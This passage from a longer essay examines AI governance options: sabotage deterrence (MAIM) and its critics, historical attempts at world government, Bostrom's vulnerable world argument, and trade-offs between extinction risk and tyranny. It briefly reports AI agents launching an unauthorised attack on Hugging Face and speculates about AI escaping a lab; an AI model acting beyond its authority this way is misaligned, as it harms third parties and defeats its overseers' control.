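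Even with good information, a government would struggle to decide when to sabotage a rival's AI project. Wildeford and Delaney compare the problem to slicing a salami, because AI improves in small steps and no single step seems worth a war. Rehman and colleagues feared that two governments watching each other for the right time to act would end up in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that a state could use the threat of sabotage to demand them. MIRI considers this circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to attack a dangerous project if it needs the inspection to find out whether the project is dangerous. It would have to threaten something else, such as an attack on an ordinary data centre, which would look more like blackmail.

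### Hendrycks and Khoja's reply

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, answered these critics in September 2025. They argue that much of the comparison with nuclear weapons is misplaced because MAIM relies on pre-emption rather than retaliation. A saboteur acts before the rival has superintelligence, so it does not need weapons that can survive a first strike. The target also does not need to know who attacked it, because the risk of losing the project deters just as well if the attacker is anonymous.

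This answers two of Wildeford and Delaney's seven points, but elsewhere in the reply Hendrycks and Khoja want early, limited attacks to show a rival that it has gone too far. A company whose training run failed mysteriously would not know which government objected, or to what. Anonymous sabotage can delay a rival, but a government that wants to bargain has to identify itself and accept the risk of retaliation.

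Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion is a clear enough example of a red line, and that vague threats can work too. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly where that line is. The example shows that a threat need not be precise, but it also supports Wildeford and Delaney's argument against MAIM, that fear of nuclear retaliation would deter the saboteur.

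Defenders of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) accept that poor information could lead to war, but say that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. That is partly right, because a frightened government might attack even if it had never heard of the doctrine. But the doctrine can still increase the danger if it leads governments to prepare attacks in advance and leave their own projects exposed.

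The reply is weakest on whether sabotage can stop a determined rival. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM would be useful even if it didn't, because the rival would have to spend money on defences and would reveal its hostile intentions. Other states could then consider "sober next steps", but Hendrycks and Khoja don't say what these would be. If sabotage has already failed, the remaining options are probably war or surrender.

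MAIM's proponents compare it to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. Iran responded by shutting inspectors out of the bombed sites, which is an awkward precedent for their hope that the threat of sabotage will lead rivals to accept inspections.

### Promising not to attack

Mazarr recommends almost the opposite of MAIM. In his plan, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and each would hide, disperse and harden its data centres so that an attack would achieve little. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want the United States to concentrate on surviving the transition, whoever leads.

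These plans would probably make a surprise attack less tempting, but they would not limit AI. Frelinger and Mueller say that theirs is not meant to slow progress. The plans therefore offer little to anyone whose main fear is that a developer will lose control of its own AI.

Mazarr's plan also depends on his forecast that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no country ever gains a sudden and complete advantage. Governments would then have little reason to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that automated research could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, which would give governments a strong reason to attack but perhaps not much time.

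### What changed in 2026?

The speed-up in AI research that Amodei reported in 2026 makes that lack of time more worrying. Hendrycks and Khoja relied on projections that a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence. Suppose a government needed three months to notice the recursion, agree on what it meant and prepare an attack. If superintelligence was a year away when the recursion began, the government would have nine months left, enough for several attempts. If it was three months away, the length of the second half of the takeoff in Gan's model, the government would have no time left to attack.

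The acceleration also began while people still directed the research, so it did not cross the line of full automation that Hendrycks proposed. MIRI proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Rivals could detect a breach more easily and would have longer to respond, but the rule would also delay many of AI's benefits.

AI has also become much better at cyber operations. Anthropic's Mythos model could hack at the level of a state by March 2026, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026). In August, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its safety framework (Bilge, 2026, *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*).

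This weakens RAND's objection that only nuclear weapons could reach enough targets, because one software attack can spread to many sites. But the same abilities help a defender find and repair its weaknesses, and rivals most want to sabotage the country with the best AI. That country could also have the best defences by the time its rivals decided to act.

Attacks that AI systems carry out without orders, like the one by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, are a new complication. A government that found intruders in its most important training run would have to consider whether a rival had sent them or they had escaped from a lab. If it guessed wrong, it might retaliate against a country that had done nothing.

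### Do governments think this way?

Mazarr judged early in 2026 that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to fear that the other would gain a decisive lead in AI. American officials assumed that they were ahead and would stay ahead. Chinese experts mostly saw a gradual competition in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model.

Chinese officials have since expressed more alarm. *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026) reported in September that China's state security minister had written that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. That statement falls well short of a threat to sabotage American AI. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on that month could carry such warnings, but they defined no red lines.

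MAIM can work only if leaders believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage. RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, which the newsletter Import AI quotes, finds that the same belief makes a preventive attack most likely, especially if leaders also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever is first. A Lowy Institute commentary adds that a government with these beliefs might rush out an unsafe system to get ahead of its rival.

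Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should try to make China more worried about a race to superintelligence. If they succeeded before the two governments had agreed on what would provoke an attack, they could cause the war that MAIM is meant to prevent.

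## How could a world government come to exist?

Threats of sabotage might restrain two rivals for a while, but they leave nobody above the rivals to settle a dispute. A *world government* would be a single authority above all states, with the recognised right and the means to enforce its law on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* gives the legal scholar Richard Falk's list of minimum features: binding rulings in all disputes between states, complete national disarmament, a world legislature able to make and enforce laws, and some form of central leadership.

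The United Nations falls well short of a world government. It has no army of its own, its General Assembly cannot legislate for its members, and its Security Council cannot act against a permanent member that uses its veto. A treaty body with inspectors, such as the IAEA, has even less power. It can inspect only what states have agreed to let it inspect, and a state can withdraw from the treaty, as North Korea did from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

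*Singleton* is a broader term than *world government*. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everyone followed and enforced. A world government would not qualify if it were too weak to put down a rebellion by its largest member.

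### Hobbes and Kant

The classic argument for government of any kind is in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Where there is no government, even a weak person can kill a strong one, so everybody gains by submitting to a common power that keeps the peace. Hobbes did not call for a world sovereign, although the same reasoning seems to apply to states, which also threaten each other and have no common power above them. He argued that states protect the work of their subjects, so a world of separate states is far less miserable than a world of unprotected individuals.

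Nuclear weapons weakened that answer. The political scientist Daniel Deudney compares states before 1945 to billiard balls and states since then to eggs, because missiles can now destroy a state in a single attack. Albert Einstein wrote in 1946 that a world government should have sole control of offensive weapons.

Immanuel Kant preferred a voluntary federation of sovereign republics. He accepted a world republic as an ideal but thought existing states would refuse it, and he feared that a single world government would become a despotism and then collapse. Most liberal philosophers since, including John Rawls, have also rejected a world state, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes many who want international bodies with real power over governments.

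In 1713, the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed that Europe's princes form a permanent league and jointly make war on any member that defied it. Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought the plan perfectly rational, but believed that only a revolution could bring it about, and that the revolution might immediately do more harm than the league would prevent over centuries.

### Could a single invention make it necessary?

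Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best-known modern argument that the world may need such an authority anyway. It compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it.

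His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. In the default condition, which is roughly that of today's world, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everybody condemns, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People and governments also have a wide range of motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves.

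His main example is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Nuclear bombs turned out to need materials that are very hard to make, but suppose they had needed only an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and a government that closed every physics department would have set thousands of clever people guessing at the reason. Once the secret was out, somebody would have used such a bomb. Governments might then have tried to confiscate the world's glass and batteries while city after city was destroyed.

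Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred from such an act. In a world of 8 billion people that is at least 8,000. If each tried once and the police stopped 99% of them, 80 would succeed. With an engineered germ that could kill billions after a single release, even one success would be too many. To have an even chance of stopping all 8,000, the police would need a success rate *r* at which

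r^8000 = 0.5

which is about 99.991%.

Reducing the number of would-be attackers helps surprisingly little. Nobody knows in advance how many people it would take to devastate civilisation with some future weapon. Suppose that number is equally likely to fall anywhere between one and a million on a logarithmic scale. Halving the number of attackers then removes only log₁₀2 ÷ 6, or about 5%, of that range, so it lowers the risk by about five percentage points. Bostrom estimates a reduction of 5 to 10%.

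He therefore concludes that the only general protection is policing close enough to catch people while they are still preparing. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, software analysing the recordings, and officers ready to intervene. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

National policing would not be enough, because a deadly germ could be made in a single state that declined to watch its citizens. Someone would have to compel that state to watch them. States can also be the danger themselves. If a new weapon let whoever struck first escape retaliation, each government would be tempted to strike before its rival did, even if it had perfect control of its own citizens. In a footnote, Bostrom includes AI in this second kind of danger, since a leading developer in a race to build superintelligence might have to choose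 between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

The strength of this argument depends on whether the urn contains a black ball. Bostrom leaves that open, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* on Overcoming Bias, replies that he has not seen a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, germs or computers. He also warns against basing policy on extreme and very unlikely cases. The lack of a trend is weaker evidence than it seems, because a black ball could arrive without one, as the atomic bomb did. But Hanson's objection does count against building worldwide surveillance now in case it is needed later.

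Bostrom answers that waiting is risky, because diplomats may need decades to agree and the warning may come only days before the danger. During the Cold War everybody could see the danger of nuclear annihilation, yet governments achieved only limited disarmament.

His argument supports only an institution that can prevent the gravest disasters, not one that governs trade, schools or taxes, and he accepts that a single dominant superpower could fill that role. He also lists less drastic, partial measures, such as having a few closely watched companies make DNA to order instead of selling the machines that make it. If such measures can cover the inventions that turn out to be dangerous, his argument gives little reason to create anything resembling a world government.

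### By consent: the Baruch Plan

Governments came closest to creating a world authority by agreement in 1946. After Stalin accepted a UN commission on atomic energy in December 1945, the United States had to decide what to propose to it. Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, led the committee that drew up a plan. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the committee's most influential adviser.

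They concluded that ordinary inspections would fail, because the same mines and factories can supply a power station or a bomb. According to Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), their report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control all the world's uranium and thorium, from the mine onwards. It would carry out every dangerous activity and leave safe ones, such as research with small quantities, to individual countries. A government that opened its own uranium mine would be breaking the rules, so nobody would have to prove what it intended.

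The authority would have no army. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's history of the plan, enforcement relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. The authority would spread its plants among many countries. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would have clear warning and a long time to respond, and could use their own plants to catch up.

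President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). He kept the international authority but insisted that violators be punished without fail and that no country be able to use a veto to protect them. The United States would dispose of its bombs only after the controls were working.

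The Soviet Union would therefore have had to admit foreign inspectors and stop its own programme while the United States still had a monopoly. Five days later its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that governments first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and only then discuss controls. The veto would stay. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But without Soviet consent the vote had no effect. Talks went on until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and the commission was wound up in 1952. The IAEA, founded in 1957, was a much weaker substitute.

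Acheson blamed the plan's failure on Baruch's additions. He thought the clause on punishment would almost certainly make the Soviet Union refuse, and that it added nothing of value because punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rules were. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge instead that failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. Mistrust had been growing since early 1945, the two governments' interests clashed around the world, and by mid-1946 the American administration had given up hope of agreement.

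The second view seems more likely. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and a softer clause on punishment would not have made him accept foreign ownership of Soviet mines. But the American government never offered to give up its bombs first, or even at the same time, so nobody knows how he would have responded to such an offer. Zaidi and Dafoe also caution that this is a single case, and that a different shock might have led to a different outcome.

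They wrote their history partly for people thinking about AI, and most of the differences they list between AI and nuclear weapons make AI harder to control. Private companies develop AI, much of the knowledge is public, it already has great economic value, and its dangers are harder to picture than a ruined city. The advantage from better AI also has no obvious limit, whereas a country with enough nuclear weapons to retaliate gains little from more. However, they thought in 2021 that today's great powers knew more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946, and that their interests were less directly opposed. Signore Galilei concludes from this history that a monopoly over a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement.

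### By threat: Russell's ultimatum

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for his pacifism in the First World War, concluded soon after Hiroshima that persuasion might not be enough to create an international authority that alone would hold atomic weapons. He wanted the United States to use its atomic monopoly, while it lasted, to create one. In *The Atomic Bomb and the Prevention of War* (1946), he argued that the Western countries should form an alliance, invite the Soviet Union to join, and put pressure on it if it refused, even at the risk of war.

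He repeated the argument in several forms until 1948. He thought that civilisation would survive a war fought while only one side had the bomb, terrible as it would be, but that a later war between two nuclear powers might destroy it. He later denied having advocated a preventive war, but in a BBC interview in 1959 he admitted that he had. He said that he had expected the Soviet Union to give way, and that a threat is useless unless one is prepared to carry it out.

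For Russell's plan to work, the Soviet Union had to believe the threat, the West had to be able to win a war with bearable losses if the threat failed, and the resulting authority had to last. There is reason to doubt all three. The United States had too few bombs and knew too little about Soviet sites to count on a quick victory. Stalin also showed during the Berlin blockade of 1948 that he would take considerable risks against a nuclear-armed opponent.

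Even after a victory, American soldiers would have had to occupy or at least inspect the largest country in the world for as long as anyone there knew how to build a bomb. The authority would have been international in name but would have depended on one country's forces. The political theorist James Burnham was franker about this and argued that a world state could arise only through imperial conquest.

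Russell was right that the opportunity would soon pass. After August 1949 the same ultimatum could have provoked a nuclear attack, and in the 1950s he became one of the leading campaigners for nuclear disarmament. The plan was ruthless, but it could have been justified if the Soviet Union had been certain to give way, because few people would have died and it might have prevented the arms race. Nobody could have been certain of that, and a wrong guess would have started the war the plan was meant to prevent.

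Bostrom also warns that creating a singleton by force is costly and dangerous when its opponents have significant power.

### By gradual growth: Wendt's prediction

A world government might come to exist without anyone planning it. In *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, Wendt (2003) argues that the ordinary conflicts of separate states will eventually produce one, and guesses that it will take less than a hundred years. He defines a world state as a worldwide monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. It would not need a president or a single army, and national forces could act on its behalf. He thought a completed European Union extended to the whole Earth would qualify.

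In Wendt's account, two pressures push states toward a world government. The first is that states that cannot trust each other compete to build better weapons, so wars become more destructive and even large states can no longer protect their people. Wendt does not think this is enough, since nuclear-armed states may prefer a stand-off to giving up their sovereignty. He adds a second pressure, taken from Hegel, which is the desire for recognition. People and nations want others to acknowledge that they have rights, and they will fight and even die for that recognition.

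In Wendt's account, the world moves through five stages. At first, states recognise no limits on what they may do to each other. They then accept each other's right to exist but still fight limited wars. As those wars become too costly, they settle disputes peacefully, and later they promise to defend one another against aggressors. That promise is voluntary, so a state can still withdraw its recognition of others and go back to killing them. Only an authority that enforces recognition removes this danger, so the last stage is a world state. The world may return to an earlier stage, but Wendt thinks it will advance again because every stage before the last is unstable.

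Wendt cites an estimate that there were 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with fewer than 200 in 2003. That fall is too slow to support his date. The number halved about every 260 years on average, and at that rate it would take about another 2,000 years to get from 200 to one. The number also rose in the twentieth century as empires broke up. Wendt replies that colonised peoples had to win recognition before they could freely join something larger. That is possible, but it means he can count both mergers and break-ups as support for his theory.

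Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that Wendt's argument neglects human choice while also relying on it. People have to decide to pool their sovereignty, and they can decide not to, as Britain did when it left the European Union in 2020. Wendt built his reputation on the claim that international anarchy is what states make of it, so he has particular reason to be wary of calling one outcome inevitable.

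Another difficulty with calling a world state "inevitable" is that a war could prevent it from ever forming. Wendt compares the world to an embryo, which becomes an adult unless disease or death interrupts it. Increasingly destructive weapons could be that interruption. Suppose that in each century there was a 10% chance that a lasting world state would form and a 5% chance of a war that permanently ended organised civilisation. The chance of ever reaching a world state would then be 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.05), or two in three.

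Wendt admits that the great powers are the main obstacle, because they already have most of what recognition would give them. He expects them to join once small states and terrorists have weapons that can threaten them. So far they have reacted differently. When North Korea acquired the bomb, the United States built missile defences and imposed sanctions rather than offering to put its own forces under a common authority. Even if Wendt is right that the world is moving towards a single government, a process that takes a century would be of little use against a danger that may arise within a few years.

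### Who would disarm the strongest?

All three routes lead to the same problem. A world government must be able to enforce its law on the United States, China and Russia, or it is only another treaty body. But it cannot be created by agreement unless those states consent, and they have the most to lose from creating something that can coerce them. They would also have to disarm voluntarily, because the authority would be too weak to force them while they were still armed.

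Wendt traces this to Hobbes, who gave people reasons to obey a sovereign that already exists. Hobbes did not show how people who distrust each other could create one, because each could safely sign the contract only if someone could already enforce it. He also did not explain who would protect the new sovereign's soldiers and police from one another.

The usual proposal is to disarm in steps. Suppose two strong states have 100 units of military strength each, all other states have 50 in total, and every state hands a tenth of its original strength to the authority each year. After *t* years the authority has 25t and each strong state has 100 − 10t. The authority becomes stronger than either of them after 2.9 years, and stronger than the two together after 4.4. Until then, the plan depends on both strong states remaining willing to disarm, and either could stop as soon as it saw that it was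 about to lose the power to do so.

Nuclear weapons make this much worse, because a state that secretly kept 20 warheads through the ninth year could still destroy 20 cities, and the authority would hesitate to attack it. Bostrom suggests that a global institution might keep a nuclear arsenal as a safeguard against anyone who broke out. That could deter a state from using its hidden warheads, but the authority still could not safely take them away. The authority's officers might also refuse to bomb their own countries.

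The problem can sometimes be solved. Thirteen American states accepted a federal constitution from 1787 onwards, when the national army had fewer than a thousand men. But they had just fought a war as allies, and Virginia, the largest, had less than a fifth of their population, so the others could hope to outweigh any one state. When eleven states tried to leave in 1861, the rest were strong enough to stop them, in a war that killed more than 600,000 people. Today, by contrast, the United States accounts for over a third of the world's military spending, and several of its possible opponents could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

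A superpower strong enough to impose a world government would not need other countries' consent. But Bostrom points out that if one country already had that much power, a weak or hidden form of global governance would presumably exist before anyone announced it. He had suggested in 2005 that a decisive lead in AI might give a single group that much power, because it could use its technology to stop everyone else from catching up. This would avoid the need for consent only if the group's rivals did not foresee it and attack first.

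## Would central control be worse than the danger it is meant to remove?

An authority that could stop forbidden computing anywhere would have to know what every powerful computer was doing and be able to overpower anyone who refused to switch one off. Its officials could use the same abilities against journalists, political opponents or a country that wanted to change the rules. People can flee a national dictatorship, and foreign governments can resist it. Under a single world government, people could not "vote with their feet", as the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* puts it. If that government made a terrible mistake, or the wrong people seized it, there would be no foreign government to put things right.

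### Kant and Caplan on a world without rivals

Kant thought that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and warned in 1795 that a world monarchy would become "a soulless despotism". Some scholars think he objected only to a world state created by conquest. Fang argues in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* that Kant would have feared one even if states had founded it voluntarily as a republic.

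On Fang's reading, Kant relied on public criticism to restrain rulers, and people mostly criticise laws whose effects they can see. Decisions made for the whole world would seem remote and abstract, so most people would stop paying attention. Kant also thought that the danger of war made rulers leave trade and industry fairly free, because a state needs wealth to defend itself. A world government would have no enemies, so it would have less reason to tolerate freedom.

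The economist Bryan Caplan developed a similar argument in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Totalitarian governments try to control every part of people's lives. They killed tens of millions of people in the twentieth century, but most did not last long. Hitler's regime fell in war after twelve years, the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China relaxed its controls after Mao's death. In extracts published by Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether these regimes were bound to be short-lived or the world was lucky.

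Caplan thinks the main weakness of totalitarian regimes is succession. Future leaders can see that freer countries are doing better, and may lose faith in the system they inherit. A regime could cut them off from foreign influence, but it would then fall behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma, because there would be no freer countries or rivals. Caplan fears that such a government might last, although Kant expected a world despotism to collapse.

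The historical evidence for this is thin, since there have been few totalitarian states. North Korea has kept its system through two changes of leader, despite having a rich democracy next door. Rivals may therefore be a weaker safeguard than Caplan suggests, though that does little to make a world without them more attractive.

Caplan puts the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years, and then last at least another thousand, at 5%. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, he lowers this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raises it to 25% if it falls to one. If every other future were as safe as the one in which the number does not fall, these guesses would imply about a 20% chance that the world unites:

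0.25 × 0.197 + 0.001 × 0.803 = 0.05

The difference between 0.1% and 25% does not measure how much danger a peaceful union would add. The 25% also covers cases where the number of countries falls to one because a state that was already totalitarian conquered all the others.

80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, roughly estimates a 0.3% chance of lasting totalitarianism over the next century. At a constant rate, that would be about 3% over a thousand years, the period Caplan's 5% covers, so the two estimates are closer than they look.

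An AI treaty would leave the number of countries unchanged, so Caplan's figures give little direct reason to fear one. He is more concerned that "overblown doomsday worries" could become the excuse for a world government that then turns totalitarian, though he adds that he has never lost a night's sleep over this (Econlib, 2008).

### Four degrees of control

*AI doomers will doom us* describes how a limit on AI might grow into a police state. Inspectors would start with data centres and specialised chips. Because developers could also train AI on ordinary processors, the inspectors would need to watch all computing, end encryption and investigate anyone who used a lot of electricity. Finally, the authority would ban other technologies it considered dangerous.

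Whether each step really leads to the next depends mostly on how little computing power dangerous AI requires. The possible controls differ greatly in how many people they affect:

| Control | Who is subject to it | Main dangers | When it stops being enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing a few hundred large data centres | Large companies and governments | Officials favour some companies or countries over others | When smaller sites can train dangerous AI |
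| Tracking all advanced chips | Everyone who makes, sells or owns them | Officials with a remote off switch can cut off a business or a country | When a handful of chips is enough |
| Restricting research | At first, thousands or tens of thousands of specialists | Censorship, and an excuse to watch critics | When forbidden methods spread anyway |
| Watching individuals | Everyone with a computer | Mass surveillance and the end of private communication | Nothing stricter is left |

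Suppose that dangerous AI now takes about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. A site with 10,000 H100 chips could perform that many operations in a year at the faster of the rates used earlier. Governments could then manage by licensing only sites of that size or larger, which satellites can probably find. But if the compute needed falls to a third each year, the number of years until *n* chips are enough is

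ln(10,000 / n) / ln 3

A hundred chips would be enough after 4.2 years, sixteen after 5.9, and one after 8.4, so licensing would turn into surveillance of individuals in less than a decade.

This explains why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research, although they call doing so "normally a bad idea". If the restrictions slowed progress in algorithms to a tenth of its present rate, it would take about 84 years before a single chip was enough. Governments would limit what tens of thousands of specialists may study to avoid having to watch billions of people. This seems a reasonable trade if the limits stay narrow, but Scher and colleagues expect that the limits may have to cover other approaches to AI as well.

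Nobody knows how much compute dangerous AI requires, and people who think it requires little must accept stricter controls from the start. The MIRI draft's ceiling is about 300 times lower than the figure in this example, so licensing only the largest sites would already not be enough.

### Would uncontrolled AI be any freer?

Supporters of control reply that the alternative could also end in tyranny. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", but they are more afraid of a few people at one company controlling a superintelligence.

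That comparison matters most if developers learn to control superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues doubt will happen in time. They think the most likely result of continuing AI development is extinction rather than dictatorship. The argument should therefore appeal more to people who are optimistic about safety but worry about who will be in charge.

80,000 Hours explains how AI could remove each of the things that have ended tyrannies. A regime with much better AI might defeat any foreign enemy, and could use surveillance to find resistance movements before they grew. Autonomous weapons would replace soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. An AI system could keep enforcing a dictator's wishes after the dictator's death, which would solve the problem of succession.

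Limits on AI would delay the most powerful policing tools, but a cap on training would leave existing models in use. Bostrom already thought in 2019 that a state could do a great deal of preventive policing with the technology of the time. If a coalition stopped companies from building better AI while its own police used existing models, it would reduce the risk of extinction but might do little to protect freedom.

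Bostrom accepts that global governance could create a "single point of failure". A world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way to live. He also warns that a surveillance system built for emergencies would be "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for anyone who later wanted to switch it on.

Even so, Bostrom thinks building such a system might sometimes make tyranny less likely, because governments that designed one carefully in calm times might avoid building a much worse one in a panic after a disaster. He adds that protection against catastrophe could be worth a somewhat higher risk of tyranny, but he gives no overall verdict. Hanson objects on Overcoming Bias that anyone who looks for overlooked benefits of stronger governance should look just as hard for overlooked harms.

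The argument for acting in calm times is persuasive for chip registers and inspections, which take years to set up and reveal little about ordinary people. It is weaker for mass surveillance, because a careful government that builds the system can't choose who will control it later.

Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China would audit each other instead of putting a single regulator in charge. Each could leave if the other abused its position, and people could still compare different political systems. But this arrangement mainly protects the two governments from each other, and does less for their own citizens or for countries that dislike a rule both governments support. A worldwide limit would also prevent any country from showing that a more permissive AI policy was safe.

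### Can rules keep the authority small?

One safeguard is to give the authority a narrow mandate. The MIRI draft deals only with AI and would permit specialised systems such as self-driving cars. But Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs more work to clearly exclude programs such as spellcheckers. They chose a broad definition because a narrow one would encourage researchers to develop superintelligence by a method it did not mention. That breadth also makes it easy for the authority to extend its control beyond the intended targets.

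Voting rules can limit the authority too. The MIRI draft's council would appoint the head of its technical body for a four-year term, renewable once, and could dismiss that person at any time. The head's emergency changes to the limits would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved them.

The original limits have no such expiry date, and either the United States or China could veto a proposal to lift them. The veto that stops the authority from taking new powers could therefore also make its existing powers permanent.

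Bostrom suggests a technical safeguard called *structured transparency*, in which several independent parties must agree before anyone can use the surveillance system, and officials see only the information they need. If three parties each had a 10% chance of approving an abuse, and decided independently, all three would approve it only 0.1% of the time. The public would get little of this protection if the government appointed all three.

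States might also keep the right to leave, though the MIRI draft's conditions make this right weak. A stronger right would protect members from an abusive authority, but it would also let a government leave to race to develop AI.

### When should the limits end?

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how governments could decide when to relax a cap on training compute. Finke reviewed arms-control and environmental agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Washington Naval Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Most of these agreements' exit rules cover states that want to leave before the goal has been reached.

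Finke grades seven approaches on four qualities. *Accuracy* means the condition is met only when the danger has fallen, and *verifiability* means everyone can tell whether it has been met. *Sovereignty* is how much freedom states keep, and *precedent* is how well the approach has worked in earlier treaties.

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
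|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A state withdraws after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Members agree on the test later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

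Each of the seven options has weaknesses. If the limits ended on a fixed date, companies could spend the last months before it preparing to race. If the limits ended after a period without AI incidents, somebody who wanted to keep them could cause an incident. A joint global project might become more powerful than any of its members, which would bring back the original worry about central control.

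Progress on safety is the most accurate condition for lifting limits, but it is hard to measure. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful output. None succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If governments had relied on the first result, they would have lifted the limits too early.

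Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement that sets up an organisation to propose the test. The proposal would need the members' approval and would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree within the five years, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end.

Under Finke's plan, a disagreement eventually ends the limits. MIRI's approach is close to the opposite, because the limits stay through any disagreement until the danger has passed, perhaps for decades. Finke's plan should suit people who mainly fear permanent control, but a government eager to race could reject every proposed test and wait for the agreement to run out.

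Finke would also let a state withdraw at four months' notice after an extraordinary event, such as an outsider's sudden progress toward frontier AI. The notice period matches the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would omit this right, because states have used similar clauses in controversial ways. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and many governments still do not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

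For someone worried about tyranny, that reasoning is backwards, because the right to leave matters most when every capable country has joined and no outside power is left to check the authority.

### Weighing extinction against tyranny

Two people could agree on all the probabilities and still disagree about central control, because they differ on how bad a lasting tyranny would be. The following figures are purely illustrative:

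| | Without central control | With central control |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Chance of lasting tyranny | 1% | 11% |
| Chance of a good future | 94% | 88% |

Give a good future a value of 1 and extinction a value of 0, and let *v* be the value of a future that includes the tyranny. Central control is then better if

0.88 + 0.11v > 0.94 + 0.01v

which is true when *v* is more than 0.6.

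| View of the tyranny | *v* | Value without control | Value with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| It ends, and humanity recovers almost completely | About 1 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| It is permanent, and the future is half as good | 0.5 | 0.945 | 0.935 |
| It is permanent and as bad as extinction | 0 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| It is permanent and worse than extinction | −1 | 0.93 | 0.77 |

The answer depends largely on whether the tyranny would end. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom 80,000 Hours quotes, counts a dystopia as an existential catastrophe only if it destroys almost all of humanity's potential. If people could still build a good future afterwards, he would call the dystopia a dark age.

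The value of *v* also depends on whose lives count. To someone who gives equal weight to all future generations, two centuries of tyranny might be a small part of a very long history, so *v* would be close to 1. But someone who cares only about people alive today would consider those two centuries as bad as a permanent tyranny. *AI doomers will doom us* objects to giving future generations equal weight because this can excuse terrible suffering now for the sake of people who may never exist.

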